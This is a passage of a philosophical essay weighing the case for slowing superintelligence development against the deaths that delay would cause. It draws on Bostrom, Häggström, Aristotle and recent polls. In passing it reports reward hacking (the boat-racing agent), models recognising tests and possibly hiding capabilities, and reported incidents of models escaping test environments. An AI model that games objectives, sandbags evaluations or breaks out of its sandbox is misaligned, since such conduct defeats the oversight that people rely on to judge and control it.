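The comparison also fits some people better than others. A man with months to live resembles the heart patient, but a healthy girl of ten does not, and the same operation could kill her. A failed superintelligence might also kill the patient's children, which a failed bypass would not. Research on ageing could lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom concedes that such therapies could justify a much longer wait. A commenter on the internet forum LessWrong complained that in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely those therapies are.

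### The dragon and the last train

Bostrom (2005) wrote *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* to make readers feel the harm of waiting. In the story, a dragon demands human lives every evening, at first ten thousand and eventually a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time. Clerks keep track of whose turn it is, and a moral adviser says that people fulfil their nature by getting eaten. Some engineers ask the king to pay for a missile that could kill the dragon, but he is busy hunting a tiger that killed one farmer. At a public hearing, a small boy cries that he wants his granny back, and the crowd takes the engineers' side. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, and the king asks why they started so late.

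The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom wrote the fable to win support for research on ageing, and it doesn't discuss AI. One of his lessons is that people stop noticing how bad a tragedy is when it happens every day and becomes "a statistic". Another is that a one-year delay in curing ageing would kill more people than live in Canada, or about 70 a minute.

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one sick girl they have read about, but will hardly notice a budget decision that lets hospitals decline and a few more patients die. The victims of slower AI would be even harder to notice. If a woman dies of cancer in 2035, her family will have no way of knowing whether an AI model trained two years sooner would have led to a drug that saved her. This makes the charge of callousness somewhat plausible, since even kind people may feel nothing for victims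 whom nobody can identify.

The people an AI catastrophe would kill are also hard to picture, because nobody can identify them until it happens. That difficulty is a reason to count both groups deliberately, and doesn't favour one over the other.

In the fable, the chief scientist tells the king a week before the planned launch that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save seven hundred thousand people, but a miss would set the project back about four years. The king thinks for almost an hour, then tells her to check everything again. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, four years would cost about 146 million lives, so the extra week is worth it if the checks lower the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. If the missile might have killed everyone in the kingdom, a much smaller reduction in risk would have justified the week.

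On launch day, a young clerk begs the king to stop the last train to the mountain, because his father is on it. The king refuses, since any disruption might make the dragon stir. Afterwards he kneels and asks the clerk for forgiveness.

### Less to lose and less time to wait

In his 2026 paper Bostrom also asks whose interests an early launch would serve. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits that go to the worse off, and Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier date. His reasoning runs as follows:

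1. Old and sick people are more likely to die before a late launch, so waiting costs them more.
2. People whose lives are going badly lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds.
3. So, if they consider only their own prospects, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.
4. Policy should give extra weight to people who are worse off, and these people are.
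5. So the best date is earlier than it would be if everyone's interests counted equally.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would cut this to 5 per cent. A woman with two years to live has an 80 per cent chance of a long life if the launch comes now, and none if it comes in ten years. Her healthy nephew will almost certainly still be alive in ten years, so his chance is 80 per cent now and about 95 per cent later. Launching now raises her chance by 80 percentage points and lowers his by about 15. If there are six people like him for every person like her, and everyone counts equally, waiting is better, because the six would lose about 90 points in total from an early launch and she would gain 80. But if her gain counts one and a half times as much because she is worse off, it becomes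 120 points, and launching now is better.

The aunt may also love her nephew and want to wait for his sake. Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out, since the young love their parents and grandparents too. He allows that these feelings might move a prioritarian slightly towards a later date, because old people mostly care about people younger than themselves.

One objection is that poor countries have young populations, so a typical poor person might have more years left than a typical rich one and be better able to wait. Bostrom replies that this isn't enough to reverse the argument. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. He says that averaging the years left to people of all ages narrows the gap considerably but does not close it.

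Bostrom seems to understate how long many of the world's poor have left to wait for the benefits of AI. For the world as a whole, he estimates the years people have left by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth. United Nations figures put life expectancy at about 67 in Ethiopia and 81 in Germany, and the median age at about 19 and 45 respectively. The same subtraction gives a typical Ethiopian about 48 more years and a typical German about 36. The method is crude, but the difference is large and counts against Bostrom's claim. His argument still has some force for poor people, because their lives are harder and they tend to die sooner than richer people in the same country.

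### When the cup is full

A prioritarian also has to decide how age affects how well off a person is. Bostrom considers several measures. On one, people with fewer years left are worse off, so the old get extra weight and the best launch date moves earlier. On another, people who have lived fewer years are worse off, so the young get the extra weight.

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each at thirty. A single dose of a drug would let one of them live to fifty. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the child has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

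Bostrom gives more attention to what he calls the "full cup" view, which compares life to a cup that is full at about seventy. On this view, dying before then is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. An early launch then looks much worse. Centuries of extra life lose most of their value, and the young have the most at stake, because a catastrophe could stop them from reaching seventy. The old would have little to lose either way. Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

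But he thinks the view confuses old age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and loss of independence. If medicine could restore an eighty-year-old's health, and her friends could expect to live on as well, he sees no reason why her next year should be worth less than a young person's. He also cites Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance. Patients still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

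This is good evidence that life after seventy matters to the people living it. But it is a problem for Bostrom's own argument, because these patients were old and sick and should have had little to lose, yet they held on to what they had. Some might still have gambled on superintelligence, which would offer far more than a year of good health, but we can't infer that from their answers.

The study also doesn't refute the related "fair innings" view, which the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams discussed. Someone can agree that an old woman's next year is worth a great deal to her and still think that a young man has a stronger claim to reach her age. Bostrom mentions this view in a footnote, but his reply to the full cup view doesn't refute it either.

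### Speaking for other people

Most of these arguments come from people who speak on behalf of the sick and the poor. In the podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss how technology can support marginalised communities. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) expects faster AI to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. They may be right about the benefits, but the hospital study shows how easily others misjudge what a sick person wants.

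In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an American federal agency, opposed using quality-adjusted life years to decide which treatments to pay for, because the measure values a year with a disability less than a year without one. Bostrom doesn't single out disabled people, but he uses the same measure, and his claim that the sick have less to lose is open to the same objection, since a disabled person who enjoys her life has as much to lose as anyone.

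Patients have also campaigned for speed. Americans with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, pressed for early access to unproven drugs, and Congress passed a law in 2021 to help them get it. But an unproven drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, so these patients' willingness to take that risk doesn't show that they would risk everyone's life on a superintelligence.

People in some poorer countries are keener on AI than people in rich ones. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports that 80 per cent of survey respondents in Indonesia thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. This is a reason for rich countries to be careful about deciding for everyone else. But the survey asked about ordinary products, and someone who likes a translation app may not want to accept the risks of superintelligence.

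Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that many people would take the gamble. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He thinks an average person offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse would think the question mad. He sees imposing the gamble on people because they are supposedly confused about what they want as a kind of paternalism he can't support. One LessWrong reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that many people, religious or not, are wary of the pursuit of immortality and might find the prize itself repellent.

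Another reader questioned whether the poor have little to lose. He feared that powerful people would make AI obey them and use it to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. Someone replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did all the work better. The reader answered that people also enjoy dominating others. If he is right, the poor could lose a great deal even if AI works as its owners intend.

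### Killing, letting die and blocking aid

Suppose three people drown in a lake on different days. On Monday, a man kills a swimmer by holding her under. On Tuesday, a walker sees someone drowning and lets them die. On Wednesday, a lifeguard runs towards the water and a bystander holds him back until it is too late. The bystander blocked a third party's aid, and most people would think him nearly as bad as the killer.

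An accelerationist can fairly say that a law against training more capable AI resembles Wednesday's case, because the government would be stopping other people who were trying to cure the sick, not merely failing to cure anyone itself.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that it matters whose aid someone withdraws. A person who abandons his own unfinished rescue usually lets the victim die, while a person who removes somebody else's aid may be killing the victim. On that view, a government that stops every AI company needs a much better reason than a company that slows its own work.

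Suppose a lifeguard is about to reach a drowning man by driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers. Holding the lifeguard back could be right, even if the man drowns, depending on how likely the boat is to hit people and whether there is a slower way round. Supporters of slowing AI think they are in the position of the person holding him back. Drug regulators make a similar claim when they delay medicines that others have developed so that they can be tested for safety, and few people call them murderers, even when people die because of the wait.

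The link between the delay and the deaths is also weaker than at the lake. Wednesday's lifeguard was already running, but nobody has yet built the AI that is supposed to cure the patients, and it might not cure them if somebody did. And murder normally involves an intention to kill, or at least an extreme disregard for life. People who want to slow AI don't need anyone to die for their plan to work, and they would be delighted if every patient recovered by some other means.

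If killing is worse than letting die, this also counts against haste. A company whose superintelligence killed people would have killed them, however good its intentions, while a government that delayed a cure would at worst have blocked aid. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. Average life expectancy is the same either way, but the moral difference is large. A plan certain to kill one person in ten so that the other nine could live for centuries would be unlike surgery, because the people it killed would get nothing in return.

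Some philosophers, especially utilitarians, think the distinction between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. On their view, the word "murder" adds nothing, and a slowdown is right if it prevents more deaths than it causes. Insisting on the distinction wouldn't help Andreessen, because if it matters, most ways of slowing AI aren't murder.

### Moved by the dying

The king in the fable knowingly let seven hundred thousand people die so that an engineer could check her work again. She was ready to launch, so he was also blocking her aid. By Andreessen's standard, he was a murderer. But it would be strange to call him callous, because he agonised over the decision and begged forgiveness for the deaths.

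The charge of callousness is most plausible against someone who cares about future generations and hardly at all about this one. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that when one counts everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Someone who took that view might come to treat 170,000 deaths a day as negligible. Barnett objects to such arguments and says the danger of AI killing eight billion people should be weighed against its potential to save and improve billions of lives.

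But a person can give one loss more weight than another and still care about both. A doctor who treats the most urgent cases first may grieve for the patient she couldn't reach. Supporters of slowing AI also don't need to appeal to future generations. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the sick and the poor too, so someone who cared only about them could still want to slow AI.

Accelerationists can be callous too. Someone who shows interest in dying patients only when a regulation threatens his investments is using them as an argument.

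### A delay designed for the dying

An accelerationist may reply that anyone can claim to care about patients, but someone who really did would design the delay to harm them as little as possible and keep looking for ways to help them in the meantime. This is a reasonable demand.

A slowdown should not affect most medical research. A reader commenting on *The costs of caution*, an essay about the downsides of slowing AI, thought that caution about large language models need not delay medicine. He suggested that people who call for a slowdown should make clear that they mean only AI on the path to dangerous capabilities. Another reader replied that an AI system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would threaten civilisation. An exemption for medical research therefore couldn't cover all of it. Nor would it fully answer Bostrom, who expects the greatest cures to come from superintelligence,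 which a pause would delay.

Bostrom thinks a pause would do most good after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they put it to full use, because researchers could then test the system itself. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the pause came too early, people would die waiting for cures while researchers learned less, and people might refuse to pause again when it would help. Those who think that building such a system is itself too dangerous will want to stop sooner, and they have to accept a longer wait for cures.

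Someone who wanted a long delay could also fund research on ageing. In his replies to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch acceptable for people alive today. Willingness to fund this research is a fair test of sincerity, because the research would help the people the delay would hurt, and supporting it doesn't require anyone to stop worrying about AI.

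The delay should also have some way of ending. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Officials might burden useful applications with paperwork while doing nothing about the real danger, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. He thinks such a ban could come about without anyone intending it, if the people in charge are never very old or very sick. They would always have good reasons of their own to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same reasons would have replaced them. Giving some seriously ill people a say in whether to extend a pause might help, though they wouldn't necessarily vote to end it, since many of them have children.

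## The reply that caution can be brave and haste reckless

Supporters of slowing AI can reject the charges of cowardice and callousness. They can reply that their fear fits the danger, that gambling with other people's lives takes no courage, and that some of the boldness on the other side only looks like courage.

### Clothes on a chair

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a conference in Berkeley that he was afraid of shapes in his bedroom as a child (*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, 2025). When he turned on the light, they were only a pile of clothes on a chair, or a bookshelf, or a lampshade. He thinks people who look closely at today's AI have the opposite experience, because the light shows them a real creature. He says others are spending huge sums to persuade them that it is only a pile of clothes.

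Clark calls himself a technological optimist, by which he mainly means that he expects AI to become far more capable soon. He also thinks researchers can probably make it work for people, but he says he is "deeply afraid". Aristotle thought that cowards despair and that confidence is the mark of a hopeful disposition. Clark is both frightened and hopeful, so he doesn't fit Aristotle's picture of a coward.

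Clark gives two main reasons for his fear. The first is that an AI system may pursue a goal in ways its makers never wanted. In 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they wrote about a system the company had trained to play a boat-racing game. The system was supposed to win races, but its real goal was a high score. It found a barrel that gave points and steered the boat through it again and again, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark sees the same problem in a language model that tries to maximise some rough measure of helpfulness. His second reason is that AI had begun to write parts of the code for its successors. He said in 2025 that AI was not yet improving itself, but he couldn't rule out that a later system would want to influence its own design.

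The boat shows that developers can fail to specify what they want, but it is weak evidence about how often such failures will be disastrous. Some of Clark's language also goes further than his evidence. He says the clothes are beginning to move, citing a newly released Anthropic model that sometimes seemed aware that it was a tool. But a program need not be alive to recognise that someone is testing it. In a preamble to the published speech, Clark says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is self-aware, since either way something complicated is happening inside it that nobody can fully explain or predict.

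That is a better argument, and later events support it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of test environments or got into real computer systems without permission.

David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fearmongering within days of the speech's publication. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Clark, and that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. The dispute was still going in August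 2026, when Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

Sacks made one claim about Anthropic's honesty and another about the danger. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, rejects the first. He has spent years judging what companies say about themselves, and he thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say.

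Albergotti describes Sacks's view of the danger as a "goldilocks" one. Sacks holds that the predictions that AI would destroy humanity or replace most workers have proved wrong, and that AI is improving gradually in a competitive market. Clark mostly fears systems that nobody has built yet, so a few uneventful years can't refute him. But Sacks has a point, because gradual improvement would give people time to find and fix faults, and Clark doesn't estimate how likely a sudden jump is. Albergotti thinks AI might keep failing at simple tasks, leading researchers to focus on making it predictable and, as a result, much safer. If that doesn't happen, he writes, companies like Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep spending billions on something they can't fully control.

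Clark also has critics who are more worried than he is. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere but thinks this makes the company hypocritical. He says that by building what it fears, Anthropic makes it acceptable for anyone else to do the same. Aristotle would partly agree, since his brave man both feels and acts as the case deserves. Clark did urge the public in his speech to force AI companies to share data on jobs, watch for harm to mental health, and publish details of misaligned systems. These are modest requests from someone who thinks he is growing a creature he doesn't understand, though Amodei has since gone further by asking the whole industry to slow down.

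### Taking Spartans for Sicyonians

People can be calm about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with courage. The sanguine people on Aristotle's list have won so often that they think they are the strongest and can suffer nothing. He compares them to drunks. They hold their ground for a while but run when things go badly. He thinks people who don't know the danger are worse, because they lack even this confidence in themselves. The Argives, for example, met a force of Spartans, took them for the less formidable Sicyonians, and fled when they discovered the mistake.

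A techno-optimist resembles the sanguine man if he is confident only because people have come through every earlier technology. Parts of Andreessen's manifesto read this way, especially the claim that people will always be the masters of technology. Sacks's point about failed predictions is similar, although he can also appeal to how AI is developing now. Some investors and voters are more like the Argives, because they favour speed and have never heard why anyone thinks people might lose control of AI. They aren't bad people, but we can't tell whether they are brave until they know what they may be facing.

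Pinker belongs in neither group. He may be wrong, but he has considered the arguments for danger and given reasons for rejecting them, rather than relying on past successes.

Aristotle thinks most rash men are also partly cowards, because their boldness is partly pretence. A critic might suspect this of someone who praises risk from a comfortable office. To show it, the critic would have to see how that person behaves when the danger arrives, and on most accounts the worst dangers of AI haven't arrived. So the suspicion is no better founded than the charge that everyone who wants to slow AI is a coward.

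These comparisons also depend on the danger being real. The Argives were mistaken only because the troops really were Spartans. If AI is as manageable as most earlier technologies, people who are calm about it are right, and their calm needs no special explanation.

The heads of the leading AI companies can't plead ignorance. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", that Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent, and that both signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction. Häggström suggests four reasons why they carry on:

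- They think someone else will build it if they don't.
- They think humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first.
- Their companies have a macho culture of "we can handle it".
- They are under commercial pressure.

He admits that guessing at other people's psychology may be uncharitable. If he is right about the macho culture, it resembles what Aristotle saw in the sanguine. The belief that someone else will build AI is like another of Aristotle's examples, in which commanders position troops with a trench behind them so that they can't easily retreat. Aristotle doesn't count their advance as true courage because they have to advance, though it may still be the right thing to do.

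None of this fits Bostrom, or the accelerationists who say openly that AI might kill everyone. They have considered the danger and think the benefits are worth it. Aristotle's brave man also knows what he stands to lose, and the happier he is, the more the prospect of losing it pains him. Aristotle adds that the best soldiers may be less brave men who have nothing else to live for and will give up their lives for small gains. So if Bostrom is right that old and sick people have less to lose from an early launch, they have a reason to take the gamble, but taking it would not show that they are braver than the young.

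An accelerationist who acknowledges the risk may be brave or desperate, but he isn't pretending to be brave, and he knows the danger he faces. Whether he may accept that risk on everyone else's behalf is a separate question.

### Whose life is at risk

Aristotle says that a man isn't a coward for fearing an insult to his wife and children, so it would be odd to call him one for fearing their deaths. A woman who wants to slow AI because she fears for her children may be wrong about the danger, but "cowardly" is a poor description of her.

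Whether a risk is brave or reckless also depends on who would bear the harm. Athanassoulis and Ross (2010), in *A virtue ethical account of making decisions about risk*, apply Aristotle's ethics to people whose risks could harm others. They judge a person by whether her decision was reasonable when she made it, not by how it turned out. They imagine a woman who could bet half her salary on the horses or spend it on food and bills for her children. If she bets, they argue, she is irresponsible and uncaring even if the horse wins and she gives the children a better life.

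This standard also applies to a much larger gamble. Häggström recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely. Three of them looked into it and agreed, but in their report, dated 1946, they called further work "highly desirable". The test had already gone ahead in July 1945. The people in charge didn't know then, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire, so on Athanassoulis and Ross's view the harmless result doesn't vindicate them.

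Athanassoulis and Ross distinguish the person who decides to take a risk, the person who would bear the harm, and the person who might benefit. If one person is all three, others should usually let her choose. In the most troubling cases, one person decides and might benefit while someone else would bear the harm.

Athanassoulis and Ross compare two people who knowingly expose others to a risk of death. One plays Russian roulette with an unsuspecting victim's life for a thrill. The other drives a well-maintained lorry carefully and hits a child who runs into the road. Most people would blame the first and not the second, so the possibility of a terrible outcome can't explain the difference. Athanassoulis and Ross point to three things that might. Pedestrians know that roads are dangerous, and society has in a sense agreed to have traffic, while the roulette player's victim had no idea of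 the risk. The lorry driver has a good reason to be on the road. Everyone, including the driver, shares the benefits and dangers of driving, since the driver's own child might have run out.

Building frontier AI lies between the two. Its makers hope to cure diseases and make people richer, which are much better reasons than the roulette player has. A catastrophe would also kill them along with everyone else. But a few companies and governments make the decisions, and their owners and leaders would probably gain more than most of the people they put in danger.

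AI companies also can't yet claim the lorry driver's excuse that he kept to the rules. They test their models for dangerous abilities, but Häggström thinks these tests are close to worthless as a guarantee. No finite number of tests can cover everything users will do with a model. A model that recognises a test might hide what it can do. And the company has to run the model to test it, so its own staff face the danger before anyone knows how great it is. His verdict is too harsh, because imperfect tests still catch some faults, just as a brake inspection does. But a driver can point to speed limits and licences that his society has accepted, and no similar rules yet cover the risk of losing control of AI.

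A techno-optimist may object that nobody could live without endangering others. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that we might run someone over on the way to work or give a friend the flu, so the possibility that AI might kill people isn't enough to settle the argument. Häggström agrees. He thinks even crossing a street carries a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He wouldn't worry about an AI model that had one chance in 10³⁰ of ending civilisation. The disagreement is over how much risk is too much and who decides.

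The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept before wanting AI development to stop. According to Häggström, Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, because he thinks that many other things might wipe people out and that AI might prevent them. Häggström won't name his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he believes is at least 10 per cent. He thinks AI companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

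He also warns against applying Aaronson's figure to one release at a time. If every new model carried its own 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent. Whatever figure Aaronson chooses for himself, his neighbour may have a lower one, and the same catastrophe would kill them both.

### The patient nobody asked

Häggström opens his paper with a taxi driver waiting at a bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it, which would save them five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström observes that the driver at least asked, while Altman has asked few if any of his eight billion fellow human beings whether he may risk their lives.

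The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because five minutes is a trivial gain and the benefits of AI might be enormous. It would be closer if one of the passengers were bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Then some of the passengers might well tell the driver to jump, but he would still have to ask them.

Bostrom's comparison with risky heart surgery assumes the patient decides. Suppose instead the surgeon decides. The patient is awake and able to talk, but the surgeon never mentions the operation, because he has calculated that it is a good bet. He puts the patient to sleep on a pretext and operates. Most people would call this an assault, even if his calculation was right and the patient woke up cured.

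Reasonable patients feel differently about risk, so the surgeon can't defend himself by saying he did what any reasonable patient would want. Weiss Goitiandia, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, describes the philosopher Nicholas Makins's argument that the patient's attitude to risk, not the doctor's, should count in medical decisions. Bostrom agrees that the patient's attitude matters, and somebody has to ask the patient to find out what it is.

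Doctors operate without consent in emergencies, when a patient is unconscious and would die before anyone could ask him. An accelerationist could say that 170,000 deaths a day make this an emergency. But most people are conscious, and most would live through the months or few years it would take to ask them what they want.

Humanity might also be better compared to a hospital ward than to a single patient. The treatment would spread through the air supply and reach every bed at once. Some patients have weeks to live and are begging for it, while others came in with a broken leg. If the treatment works, it will cure them all, and if it fails, it will kill them all. The surgeon can't treat only the volunteers, and no patient can consent for the others.

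Häggström acknowledges that medicine's rule of informed consent, which lets each patient refuse, is ill-suited to projects that could harm many people. If every person on Earth could veto any engineering project that might harm him, nobody could build anything large, and much of the progress that made people richer would have stopped. But if some people can't refuse, then, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, "informed consent" is the wrong name for what they are giving. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democracy. For that, he thinks, countries would need elections in which the risks of AI were a central issue and voters understood them, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

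In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström says a solid majority of the world's people should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls this "shockingly elitist". Clark, though optimistic, also thinks the rest of the world deserves a vote.

No institution could hold such a vote. A majority might also be wrong or badly informed, and it would be risking the lives of everyone who voted the other way. But Häggström's demand is less extreme than it sounds, because people already let majorities impose some risks on minorities, as when a country votes to build nuclear power stations or go to war. It is harder to defend a few companies making such a decision for the whole world.

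### The patients who never agreed to wait

A dying man in the ward could answer that he didn't consent to waiting, any more than the others would have consented to the treatment. If the treatment would save him and the others refuse it, they will live and he will be dead by spring.

This is a serious reply, and it means consent alone can't settle the matter. Some patients will object whether or not the hospital gives the treatment this month. A rule that nobody may suffer a serious loss without agreeing to it would forbid both choices. Häggström noticed that a universal veto would stop almost every large project. Giving dying people a veto over delay would likewise stop almost every safety rule that holds back a medicine.

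For people who think killing is worse than blocking aid, one of the differences between the two impositions is that the surgeon might kill the patients who want to wait, while those patients would only be blocking the dying man's treatment.

Delay does most harm to the old and the ill, while a failed superintelligence might kill everyone, so haste endangers more people. But Athanassoulis and Ross also ask whether the people who decide share the danger, and here the techno-optimist has a good point. If a healthy forty-year-old official delays AI by five years, she will probably survive the delay and be safer for it, while most of those who die because of it will be other people. The head of an AI company who goes too fast will die along with everyone else. So delay can come close to the case Athanassoulis and Ross find most troubling, in which one person decides and benefits while another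 bears the harm.

For the man who dies waiting, the loss is as final as it would be in a catastrophe. But a government that slows AI this year can reverse that policy next year, while nobody could reverse the launch of a superintelligence that got out of control. This is a strong reason to treat the two impositions differently when the delay is short and someone has to justify renewing it, but a weaker one when the delay has no end date.

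Athanassoulis and Ross, who aren't writing about AI, add two considerations that favour waiting. They think some outcomes are so bad that people should never, or almost never, risk them, even when the probability is low, and that a risk is harder to justify when there are safer ways to reach the same end. If slower AI, or medical research that doesn't depend on superintelligence, could save most of the same patients, the case for haste is weaker. But they also show that judgements about which option is safer can change. Fossil fuels seemed a safe alternative to nuclear power until people understood global warming. Slowing AI could likewise have its own dangers.

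Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, who can't be asked for their views. Pollsters have asked people alive now about the pace of AI development. In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed was about right, and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. Labow reports in her summary for the pollsters, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), that eight in ten thought the government should give priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. Only about half thought promoting innovation was as important.

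However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans wanted to stop AI altogether, and that the general preference was to slow it down. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most expected AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed too or America already had a comfortable lead.

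These answers undermine any claim that the public is impatient for faster AI. In the AP-NORC poll, people who thought AI was moving too fast outnumbered those who thought it was moving too slowly by eight to one. Most Americans also expect medical breakthroughs from AI, so they are unlikely to want a slowdown only because they have forgotten the benefits.

But an opinion poll isn't informed consent, and neither poll measured how many years people would wait for a cure to avoid a given risk of extinction. Some of those who said "too fast" had other worries. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, was most afraid that self-driving trucks would take his job. Both polls covered only Americans, and Häggström's world majority might not agree with the American one. Indonesians, for example, are much keener on AI products.

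The polls also provide little evidence of what dying people think. If Bostrom is right that older people have more reason to hurry, they should be less worried about speed than the young. In the AP-NORC poll, people over 60 were less concerned than people under 30. But that may be because younger people worry more about finding work, and CBS News found that opinions about AI didn't closely follow age. A poll of seriously ill people that described both the possible cures and the possible catastrophe would be much more useful.

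Neither side has everyone's consent, but a launch would be the greater imposition because it would put everyone's life at risk and couldn't be undone. Limited evidence also suggests that the public favours going more slowly. These points support a renewable delay much more than a permanent ban, which few Americans want and which the dying would have the most reason to resent.

### Leaving before the shares vested

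Caution can also require personal sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, writing on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares, which would have vested after six.

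He qualified some of his warnings. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*, he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He told interviewers that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. He also thought people were using an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster, which is much the same charge accelerationists make against him.

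*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. International Business Times Australia quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon had given up his stake in Anthropic, so it is hard to believe he was promoting the company, though Sacks might say that a company worth a fortune benefits from making its product sound so powerful.

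A more awkward objection is that sounding the alarm now makes people famous. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, and CNN, the Wall Street Journal and WIRED interviewed him. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes an anonymous user who complained that Coxon had used the attention to offer "zero solutions". That isn't quite fair, because he called for AI companies to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though he didn't work out how either would happen.

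Aristotle says boxers endure heavy blows for a small prize. Critics could say that Coxon did the opposite, gaining a lot of attention and losing little, since a researcher with his experience can probably find another well-paid job. But he knew he would lose the shares, and he could only guess how many people would read his post. Even if he wanted the attention, his resignation would resemble the courage of citizen-soldiers, whom Aristotle respected even though they act partly for honour.

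Hubinger's case is harder to judge. He said publicly that his employer wasn't clearly on track to make superintelligence safe, which many employees would be afraid to do, and he kept his job. Some would say he is doing more good inside the company than he could outside it, while others would say that someone who thinks his industry has more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone should leave it. He and Coxon may both have needed courage, and one of them may still have made the wrong choice.

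Calling for caution is also becoming more popular. Most of the public thinks AI is moving too fast, and the heads of several AI companies have endorsed a slower pace, so it may take more nerve to tell an audience that AI should go faster. Caution probably takes the most courage out of public view. An engineer who sees a strange test result the night before a release may have to hold up hundreds of colleagues while a rival company is days from releasing its own model. Nobody will interview her about it, and if the fault turns out to be trivial, her colleagues may call her timid. Aristotle thought that staying steady in a sudden alarm shows more courage than facing a danger one has foreseen, because there is no time to prepare.

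## Counting the deaths that delay would cause and prevent

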